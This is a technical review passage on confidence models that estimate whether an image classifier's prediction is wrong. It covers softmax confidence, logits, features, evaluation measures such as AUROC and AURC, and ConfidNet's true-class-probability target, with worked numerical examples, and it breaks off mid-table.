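# Confidence models that read a classifier's logits, predicted class and internal features

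## The classifier, the confidence model and the measures used to judge it

A confidence model is a second model, usually a small one, that estimates how likely a trained classifier's answer is to be wrong. In a typical medical use, the classifier assigns a stage of liver fibrosis (scarring that can end in cirrhosis) to a CT scan, and the confidence model determines whether to accept that answer or send the scan to a radiologist. The system in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* works in a similar way, and in its tests it reduced the need for radiologist assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. This reduction is useful only if the classifier was right about most of the scans that bypass the radiologist, so the confidence model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones without access to the true stage.

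### From the image to the predicted class

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last hidden layer produces the penultimate features, a vector z. In the notation of Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, a final linear layer then multiplies z by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b:

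v = Wz + b

The result v holds one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

πᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, which always has the largest probability. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network with 512 penultimate features and 10 logits on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

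The standard measure of confidence is the largest softmax probability, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), which requires no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established it as the baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but also showed that it is unreliable as a probability. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%, and a handwritten-digit classifier had an average MSP of 91% on random noise. MSP still works as a baseline because correct predictions tended to score higher than wrong ones.

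There are two reasons to look beyond MSP. First, it is the largest class probability whether or not that class is correct, so it is high for many errors too. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, found that the scores of correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 overlapped considerably, and proposed a confidence model called ConfidNet in response. Second, MSP reduces the whole feature vector to one number, and near any given input only one direction of movement in feature space changes that number to first order. For a vision network with 768 penultimate features, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, count 767 directions to which MSP is locally insensitive. Two images can therefore have the same MSP but very different features. Shin and Kim acknowledge that whether the neglected directions carry any information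 about errors is a separate, empirical question.

### What the confidence model can read

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) described this arrangement in general terms in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. They call the base classifier the base model and the confidence model the meta-model. The confidence model G learns from the base classifier's successes and failures on labelled examples to predict whether it will be correct. A black-box version receives only the classifier's output π, so its score is c = G(π). A white-box version also receives the outputs of the hidden layers, so its score is c = G(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the output of layer i. MSP is the simplest black-box score and requires no training.

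The classifier normally stays frozen while the confidence model trains. Sometimes it has to: *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) notes that medical models can be large or proprietary, so changing their weights is expensive or forbidden. If a proprietary model's hidden layers are also inaccessible, as they may be, only the black-box version of the confidence model can be used.

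A learned confidence model can end up deferring cases by their class rather than by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, a risk that a plain threshold on MSP does not have. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One of their systems fed the softmax outputs of several networks, along with two measures of how spread out those outputs were, into a small neural network that could either give a label or defer to a human expert. It learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, regardless of whether it would have classified them correctly. They tested only two learned methods on one dataset, so the result is only a warning, but it shows why a drop in the experts' workload is weak evidence that a confidence model works well.

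### Familiar mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can fail on an ordinary input of a kind it trained on, or it can receive an input for which it has no correct label. Xia and Bouganis give the example of a pet classifier receiving a photograph of a car. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". "Out-of-distribution" is also used more loosely. For example, Wundram and Baumgartner apply it to eye photographs with added blur or noise, which still have a correct diagnosis.

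The distinction matters because a score can improve at one task by getting worse at the other. OOD detection aims to accept all familiar inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong, but a hospital would want to reject those mistakes along with the unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis compared MSP with Energy, the logarithm of Σₖ exp(vₖ), on a 200-class image task with nature photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. Energy was better at OOD detection because it scored the classifier's mistakes more like its correct predictions, which made it worse at rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together.

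*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes using two scores, each with its own threshold. Its measures give the performance at the best available pair of thresholds, so the results can never be worse than those of the single-threshold versions. This guarantee follows from how the measures work and is not evidence that the scores are better.

Two sorts of uncertainty lie behind the two sorts of failure. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data: a scan may fit two neighbouring stages of fibrosis equally well, and no amount of training will settle which is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. An even split between two classes is a sensible softmax output for the ambiguous scan, but the output may not be sensible for an input far from the training data, as the 91% on random noise shows. Xia and Bouganis point out that a system which only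 has to reject bad predictions need not separate the two sorts of uncertainty. The distinction matters when someone has to decide what to do about the rejections, because collecting more scans can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

### The measures, on ten predictions

A confidence score ranks well if right answers score above wrong ones, and it is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Neither property implies the other. The table lists ten invented predictions, seven of them right, in order of confidence. Coverage is the share of predictions that pass a confidence threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those that pass. Each row gives both measures for a threshold set at that row's score.

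| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.70, seven predictions pass and one of them is wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 1/7, or 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves four predictions and increases the risk to 25%, because the wrong prediction, scored at 0.95, still passes. If nothing passes, the risk is undefined, and Gogulapati insists that it never be recorded as zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for retinal disease, reports two measures from such a table, the risk at 90% coverage (here 22%) and the largest coverage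 that keeps risk within 5% (here 20%).

AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten predictions include seven right and three wrong, which gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs to compare. Two right predictions score above the mistake at 0.95, six above the mistake at 0.66 and all seven above the mistake at 0.45. The ranking therefore orders 15 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

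The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that pass at the highest threshold that lets through at least 95% of the right ones. It corresponds to a single point on the curve. Here all seven right predictions have to pass, so the threshold is 0.58. Two of the three mistakes also pass, a rate of 67%.

AUPR-Error, the main measure in Corbière and colleagues' experiments, counts errors as the positive class. The calculation flags predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. Precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8 at the three errors, and the average of these, one common way to compute the area under the curve, is 0.68. In a large sample, random confidence scores would give an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the classifier's error rate,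 so the measure can mislead when used to compare classifiers. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, MSP's AUPR-Error was 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on the harder CIFAR-100, because the second classifier made more errors, even though MSP's AUROC fell from 93% to 87%.

Averaging the last column of the table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC: 0.187, where lower is better. A perfect ordering of the same predictions would still score 0.065, since three of them are wrong in any order. Shin and Kim subtract that floor and report the excess, here 0.122. Another objection is that one confident mistake can swamp the average, and the mistake at 0.95 does contribute 0.143 of the 0.187. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) replaces selective risk with the share of all predictions that both pass and are wrong. The area under the new curve, AUGRC,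 depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the ten predictions it is 0.105. The formula also implies that, for one frozen classifier, AUGRC and AUROC always rank competing confidence scores in the same order.

Calibration needs other measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It is 0.184 here, and nearly half of that comes from the mistake made at 0.95 confidence. (A multiclass version compares the full set of class probabilities with the true label.) Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Gogulapati uses 15 bins and *Beyond Accuracy* uses 10. Ten predictions are too few to bin this way, but overall their mean confidence is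 79.5% and their accuracy is 70%. Halving every score would keep the predictions in the same order, so AUROC would stay at 0.71, but mean confidence would drop to about 40%.

On real images, too, a model can rank its predictions better while being less well calibrated. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared the better of two networks with an average of both on 917 cell images. Averaging cut AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raised the coverage reachable without error from 18.3% to 72.8%, but ECE worsened from 0.0247 to 0.0339. The dataset is small, though AURC improved in all five of its test splits. The averaged model is better for choosing which slides go to a specialist, but its scores are less reliable as literal probabilities.

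Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the logits by one number before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change the ranking of inputs, as Chen and colleagues write, although Corbière and colleagues write that it does not. For example, take one input with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. Dividing the logits by 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63, so the second input now ranks higher. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, though, scaling left performance essentially the same.

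### Origins in speech recognition and translation

Learned confidence estimation was used in speech recognition and machine translation before it was used on image classifiers. One NeurIPS reviewer of the ConfidNet paper, *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), said that speech recognition already had a very similar task, and another pointed to *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004). The published version cites work from both fields. *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (Gillick, Ito and Young, 1997) combined several scores into the probability that a recognised word was correct. *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, 1997) did the same with a neural network that took 13 features of each word. Judging words right or wrong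 from the overall success rate alone gave an error of 48.9%, compared with 31.4% for the best single feature and 27.7% for the network.

Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, described the method as widespread in speech recognition but still almost unknown elsewhere in language processing. They added a small neural network to each of three models that suggested the next words to a translator, and set the threshold to keep 80% of the correct suggestions. The share of wrong suggestions rejected rose from 66% to 77% for the model with the poorest probabilities, and from about 75% to 76% for the other two. All three ended up nearly level, which suggests that the network mostly corrected bad probabilities and added little where they were already good.

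## Choosing the inputs: what logits, predicted class and features each reveal

A classifier computes logits from its features z, softmax probabilities from the logits, and the predicted class from the probabilities. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so a confidence model that reads only a later signal may have less information than one that reads an earlier signal.

### What each step discards

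Softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. Adding c to every logit multiplies every exp(vᵢ) by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

exp(vᵢ + c) / Σₖ exp(vₖ + c) = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Softmax discards nothing else. Taking logarithms gives log πᵢ = vᵢ − log Σₖ exp(vₖ), and the last term is Energy, the score that Xia and Bouganis compared with MSP. The probabilities and the Energy together therefore determine all the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *ViM* that softmax discards the norm, or overall size, of the logits. This is slightly too strong, because changing the norm can change the probabilities. For example, doubling the logits 3, 1 and 0 doubles their norm and raises the top probability from 0.84 to 0.98.

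The final layer discards far more information if there are more features than classes. If Wd = 0 for some direction d, then W(z + d) + b = Wz + b, so moving z along d changes no logit. In Gogulapati's network, W has 10 rows and 512 columns. Its rank is at most 10, so at least 502 dimensions of z don't affect the logits. This argument does not apply to the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 classes. Shin and Kim point out that its final layer can preserve all of z. In that case, information is lost later, when MSP reduces the logits to one number.

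The predicted class keeps only the position of the largest logit, which in a ten-class problem is one of ten labels.

A small classifier with four features and three classes shows both kinds of loss. Its logits are simply its first three features.

| Input | Features z | Logits | Softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 3.17 |
| B | (3, 1, 0, 6) | (3, 1, 0) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 3.17 |
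| C | (8, 6, 5, 0) | (8, 6, 5) | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 8.17 |

A confidence model that reads only the softmax output must give all three inputs the same score. The logits separate C from A and B, because each of C's logits is 5 higher. Only the features separate B from A, through the fourth coordinate, which W ignores. That coordinate helps the confidence model only if the classifier's accuracy differs between inputs like A and inputs like B. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and the classifier is right on 95% of the first and 65% of the second. Without the features, the best estimate for both is 80%.

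Inputs like B exist for real classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that heavily altered images while changing z only in directions that W maps to zero. The results resembled nothing in the training data, yet the classifier's confidence stayed high.

Wang and colleagues compared scores based on features, logits and probabilities, using a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested OOD detection, so AUROC here measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. On photographs of textures, a score that measured how far z lay outside the main subspace of the training features reached 98%, while the best score based on logits or probabilities reached 87%. On photographs of plant and animal species, the feature score reached 77% and the best of the others reached 93%. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to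 the feature score ignoring which class an image resembles. A classifier's ordinary mistakes may affect these scores differently than unfamiliar inputs do.

### Why supply logits and class when the features determine them

A confidence model that reads z could compute the logits if it knew W and b, and from them the probabilities and the predicted class. It therefore seems to need no other input. In Shannon's information theory, which sets no limit on the receiver's computing power, these quantities add no information beyond z about whether the classifier is right.

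A small confidence model does have limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of models that the observer can use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

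If V contains every possible model, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted V, processing a signal can increase the usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, creates usable information for readers who can't break the cipher, though it adds none for those who can. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a newer measure based on the same principle.

For a confidence model, Y is whether the classifier was right, and V might be all logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. A two-class classifier's mistakes might cluster where its two logits are nearly equal. MSP is 0.98 when the logits differ by 4 in either direction and 0.5 when they are equal. As the difference goes from −4 to 4, a weighted sum of the features can rise or fall steadily, but it cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. A logistic regression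 on z therefore cannot reproduce MSP, but one that takes MSP as an input needs only a single weight to use it.

Raw logits are weighted sums of the features z, so adding them to a logistic regression on z does not let it express anything new, but it does make a good solution easier to find from few errors. Gogulapati fitted the combined scores on 1,000 images, of which the classifier got only 76 wrong. A logistic regression on all 512 features would have 513 parameters, almost seven per error, while one on MSP and entropy (a measure of how evenly the softmax spreads its probability) has three. The classifier learned the 5,130 weights and biases in its final layer from 45,000 labelled images, and a confidence model that reads the logits benefits from those images too.

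A larger confidence model could learn to find the largest logit on its own, but it would need more data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. Their bound grows with the complexity of the model family V and typically shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

### What the predicted class adds at equal MSP

The same MSP can correspond to different accuracies for different predicted classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, construct a classifier that predicts class 1 and class 2 equally often, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right 20% of the time when it predicts class 1 and always right when it predicts class 2. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it passes an ordinary calibration check. Ranking these predictions by MSP is no better than guessing, because they all have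 the same score. A confidence model that also reads the predicted class can learn to score class 1 predictions 0.2 and class 2 predictions 1.0, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 if ties count as half.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in a real network, a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10. For test images with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the mean confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same. But the network was right about 20% of the time when it predicted class 1 and about 90% when it predicted class 8. These two figures must come from few images, since nearly 92% of the test images had a confidence above 0.9. In that top range, confidence and accuracy differed by about one percentage point overall but by about five points for class 4, which made up roughly 8% of all test images.

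A logistic regression can use the predicted class by adding a separate constant for each class to the log-odds of being right. If it otherwise leaves MSP unchanged, lowering 0.545 to 0.2 for class 1 takes a constant of about −1.57. The same constant would lower a confidence of 0.95 to 0.80, whether or not the classifier is unreliable there. Correcting low and high confidences differently within a class takes a second parameter per class, and Gogulapati's 76 errors average fewer than eight per class. Including the predicted class also makes it easier for a confidence model to defer by class alone, the failure that Wundram and Baumgartner found in glaucoma screening.

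### How much the size of the logits reveals

Softmax loses only one number, so the case for reading logits instead depends on whether that number is related to mistakes. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found such a relationship in a handwritten-digit classifier with 99.65% accuracy. The largest logit averaged 16.5 for ordinary digits, but 10.8, 8.8 and 3.4 for three sets of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

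Aigrain and Detyniecki then trained Introspection-Net, a confidence model that reads only logits. It has three layers of 128 neurons and learns to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Its training set contained 5,000 ordinary images and 700 from each of eight other sets: misclassified images, the three adversarial sets, two kinds of random noise and two unrelated image collections. They covered parts of the digit images with black patches to get enough errors. They ran the same experiment with a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC in percent for four of the eight sets. BIM and DeepFool are two of the methods for making adversarial examples.

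| Test set | Digits, MSP | Digits, Introspection-Net | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 86.3 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| BIM | 76.0 | 95.8 | 14.4 | 97.9 |
| DeepFool | 98.1 | 98.2 | 95.0 | 89.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 99.9 |

Introspection-Net improved only slightly on MSP for ordinary errors. The large gains came on adversarial images and noise, where MSP sometimes did much worse than chance because the classifier was more confident on the altered images than on the originals. But Introspection-Net had trained on the same kinds of adversarial image and noise, so the results do not show that it would recognise kinds it had not seen. Aigrain and Detyniecki call this need for examples one of its main drawbacks. They did not train a similar network on the softmax output, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constant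 that softmax discards and how much from training.

Without training, the designer of a score has to decide in advance what a large constant added to every logit means, and published scores treat it differently. Energy is 8.17 for input C from the earlier table and 3.17 for A, so it rates C as more familiar. Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022), in *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, propose dividing the gap between the two largest logits by the absolute value of their sum. That score is 0.5 for A and 0.14 for C, so it rates C as less certain. It can also exceed 1 when a logit is negative (3 and −1 give a score of 2), although Taha and colleagues state that it always lies between 0 and 1.

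The value of logit size depends on the task, even for one architecture. With a ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues found that the largest raw logit detected OOD inputs better than MSP, with a mean AUROC of 94.6% against 89.4%. Shin and Kim used the same architecture to rank right predictions above wrong ones on distorted and unusual images, and the largest logit did worse than MSP, at 80% against 85%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also found Energy weak at detecting errors, and attributes this to final layers that leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

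The scale also differs between classifiers. To let through only 10% of the errors, Taha and colleagues needed a threshold on their gap score of 0.99 for a language model and 0.78 for an image model with the same F-measure (a summary of precision and recall). A confidence model that reads logits therefore has to be refitted for each base classifier.

### Reading earlier layers

The signals so far all come from the last hidden layer or later. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier layers are more useful. They studied regression, so the base network predicts a number and the second model estimates the variance of the error. They froze the network and fitted the variance model on held-out data, because a large network can fit its training data so closely that almost no errors remain there. The variance model takes a weighted sum of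 a layer's outputs and passes it through a function that keeps the result positive.

They compared five layers of a network that predicts properties of molecules, five of a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, and four of a network for tabular data. Together, the networks predicted 13 targets. The table shows the negative log-likelihood for age and for U₀, one of the molecular energies. This measure penalises variances that are too small or too large for the actual errors, and lower is better. The last row assumes the same variance for every input.

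| Input to the variance model | U₀ | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer compared | −2.94 | 3.40 |
| Best intermediate layer | −3.37 | 3.39 |
| Last layer | −0.84 | 3.79 |
| All layers together | −3.22 | 3.48 |
| Ensemble over layers | −3.46 | 3.25 |
| None (constant variance) | −2.85 | 3.43 |

On both targets, the last layer did worse on average than a constant prediction. Its results varied widely across three runs, with standard errors of 1.84 and 0.28, so instability partly explains the poor averages. An intermediate layer beat the last layer on all 13 targets, although choosing the best layer by its test results somewhat overstates its advantage.

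One possible explanation is that the last layer has lost the information. If y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, where ε is random noise, the best prediction of y depends only on x₁ and the size of the error depends only on x₂, so a network trained to predict y can drop x₂ without losing accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the last layer still contains the information, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

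To find out, Jordahn and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network. With only the last layer as input, the network matched the best intermediate layer on ten of the 13 targets and closed part of the gap on U₀. So in most cases the last layer still contained the information, but the weighted sum could not use it. Age was one of the two targets where the gap remained, which is consistent with a real loss of information in the last layer. The small neural networks had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the ensemble, and some failed badly when the penalty on large weights was poorly chosen.

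The ensemble fits a separate variance model to each layer and averages the resulting distributions, all centred on the base network's prediction. This avoids having to choose a layer, and the averaging needs no further training. On another molecular energy, with only 200 held-out molecules, the ensemble outperformed networks trained from the start to predict both value and variance. The ensemble generally had the best likelihood, but a single model using all the layers together was usually better calibrated. On the same energy, that model was also better at distinguishing familiar molecules from those in another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.71.

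These results may only partly apply to classifiers. Jordahn and colleagues argue that regression is more vulnerable to this kind of loss. A smooth classifier must split its probability evenly between two classes at the boundary between them, so its output is uncertain nearby, whereas a regression network's prediction doesn't constrain its variance in this way. There were exceptions even in regression, such as one large chemistry model in which all the layers worked about equally well. In one image classification case, Wang and colleagues report that adding earlier layers to the last one lowered the mean AUROC for OOD detection from 87% to 56%. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the nearest class average relative to their usual spread.

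### Scaling, dimension and class encoding

Features, logits and probabilities have different scales, and a signal with small values can have little effect when combined with one with large values. Gogulapati standardised each signal before fitting the logistic regression, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues combined logits with a length measured in feature space, so they multiplied the length by a constant that made its average equal to that of the largest logit. None of the larger or smaller constants they tried worked better overall.

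Shin and Kim replace each signal with its percentile among correctly classified validation images. This stops a few extreme values from dominating, but two inputs with values more extreme than those of every validation image get the same score. Many MSP values are close to 1, so converting them to log-odds can also help. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 differ by less than 0.001, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5, a difference that a linear model can use more easily.

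Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to shorten z, keeps only the directions along which the training features vary most. These may be the wrong directions to keep if the confidence model also reads the logits. Suppose the training features of the four-feature classifier vary mainly in their first three coordinates. PCA with three components then keeps what the logits already contain and drops the only coordinate that separates B from A.

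Wang and colleagues keep the length of the part that PCA leaves over, which would be 0 for A and 6 for B. They count 1,000 directions as main for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones, and the results changed little over a wide range of values. In earlier layers of an image network, each feature has a value at every position in the image, so Jordahn and colleagues averaged over the positions before fitting the variance model.

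The predicted class is usually encoded with one input per class, set to 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. A single input holding the class number would force a linear model to treat class 5 as halfway between classes 4 and 6. But with many classes, there may be too few errors to learn a weight for each. A classifier with 81.3% accuracy, like Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network, would make about 9,350 errors on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or roughly nine per class. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that many calibration methods fail in such problems, and that standard methods improve significantly when all classes are pooled into a single problem of predicting whether the classifier is right. Pooling the classes gives up the class-specific corrections that Gupta and Ramdas recommend.

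A confidence model can also account for the predicted class with a single weight, applied to a distance that depends on that class. Gogulapati measures the distance from an image's features to the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class, using between 86 and 98 such images per class. Shin and Kim instead apply PCA and measure the distance from the leftover part of z to its hundredth-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.

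## Choosing the training target and the training examples

The designer of a confidence model has to decide what number it should output for each example and which examples to train it on. The simplest target is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. The main alternatives are the probability that the classifier gave to the true class and the classifier's loss, which is the quantity it was trained to minimise. Finding suitable examples is often harder than choosing a target, because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes for the confidence model to learn from.

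### What each target records

The true-class probability, or TCP, depends on the correct label, so it is known during training but not after deployment. Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log TCP. A low TCP therefore means a high loss, but the two have different scales. The table gives the targets for four invented predictions by a ten-class classifier, with variants of TCP in the last two columns.

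| Prediction | Top probability | TCP | Label | Loss | TCP ratio | TCPα |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Hesitant and right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow miss | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The narrow miss and the confident mistake have the same label but different TCP values. However, the narrow miss has the same TCP value as the hesitant right answer.

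In the NeurIPS paper that introduced ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues state two guarantees. If TCP is above 1/2, the classifier is right, because the other classes share less than 1/2 between them. If TCP is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the classifier is wrong, because the K probabilities average 1/K and so some other class must have a higher one. With ten classes, TCP values from 0.1 to 0.5 can belong to right or wrong predictions, as the two predictions at 0.40 show. This range disappears with two classes and runs from 0.001 to 0.5 with 1,000. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little actual overlap between the TCP values of right and wrong predictions. But ConfidNet outputs only an estimate of TCP, so an output of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right.

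The TCP ratio divides TCP by the top probability. It is 1 for every right prediction, but it can also be close to 1 for a narrow miss. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, enlarge the denominator for wrong predictions only. If p* is the true-class probability and p̂ the top probability, their target for a wrong prediction is

TCPα = p* / (p̂ + p* + α)

and their target for a right one is 1. They prove that the target for an error always stays below 1/(2(1 + α)), which is 0.45 for the α of 0.1 used in the table. This separation cannot by itself make TCPα a better target than the label, since the label separates right from wrong by the largest possible margin.

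TCP also has the drawback that even a confidence model that learned it perfectly could rank some inputs in the wrong order. With squared error, the best output for an input is the average of the target over the labels that the input might have. For the right/wrong label, that average is the chance that the classifier is right. For TCP, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, it is the sum of their squares. Suppose the classifier gives one input 0.51 and 0.49 for two classes, and gives another input 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of nine others. The classifier is more likely to be right on the second input (55% versus 51%), but the expected TCP is lower there, at 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325 versus 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.50.

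The example shows that ConfidNet's output need not match the probability that the classifier is right, although *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes that output as calibrated. The practical argument for TCP is that a graded target may be easier to learn when there are few errors.

### How ConfidNet learns true-class probability

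ConfidNet takes the classifier's penultimate-layer features as input and passes them through five dense layers, in which each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A sigmoid keeps the final output, ĉ, between 0 and 1. In the first stage of training, the classifier stays frozen while the five layers learn to minimise the average of (ĉ − TCP)².

The second stage copies the classifier's encoder, the layers that turn an image into features, and trains the copy together with the five dense layers at a lower learning rate. The original encoder does not change, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. Corbière and colleagues also turned off dropout, which disables random units during training, because it could make the copy too different from the original. Fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement.

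The table gives AUPR-Error in percent for three classifiers. The first is a perceptron with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the tests five times in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, and the last two columns give their averages.

| Classifier | MSP, 2019 | ConfidNet, 2019 | MSP, five runs | ConfidNet, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
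| MNIST perceptron | 37.70 | 57.37 | 47.25 | 59.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 48.37 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.99 | 73.68 | 71.30 | 73.55 |

ConfidNet did better in every comparison, but only the perceptron showed a very large gain. AUROC rose less, from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100 in the 2019 tests. MSP's result for the perceptron differs by almost ten points between the two papers. The spread over the five runs was only 1.67 points, so the underlying classifiers probably differed.

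Much of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from fine-tuning the second encoder. In the 2019 results, ConfidNet's AUPR-Error was 72.68% before fine-tuning and 73.68% after, compared with 71.99% for MSP. In the five-run paper, ConfidNet averaged 71.30% before fine-tuning, the same as MSP, so the dense layers alone gave no average improvement. A fine-tuned ConfidNet is in effect a second image network, and Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that it doubles the computation.

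*Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (Tsiligkaridis, 2020) also compared learned TCP with MSP. With learned TCP, AUPR-Error rose from 52.0% to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.5% to 85.9% on a 200-class image task, but fell from 47.1% to 46.4% on small clothing images.

These are early results, and later benchmarks cast doubt on ConfidNet's advantage. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested loss predictors of this kind on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. The loss predictors had a higher AUROC than CLIP's version of MSP on CIFAR-10 (96.6% against 89.9%) but a lower one on ImageNet (78.7% against 80.8%).

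### When the right/wrong label works better

Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on other targets. The table shows AUPR-Error in percent for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CamVid (road scenes where the classifier labels every pixel). Focal loss is a form of cross-entropy that gives more weight to hard examples, and the ranking loss penalises ConfidNet for scoring a classifier's error above a correct prediction.

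| Training target | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MSP) | 48.18 | 45.36 | 48.53 |
| TCP, squared error | 50.72 | 49.94 | 50.51 |
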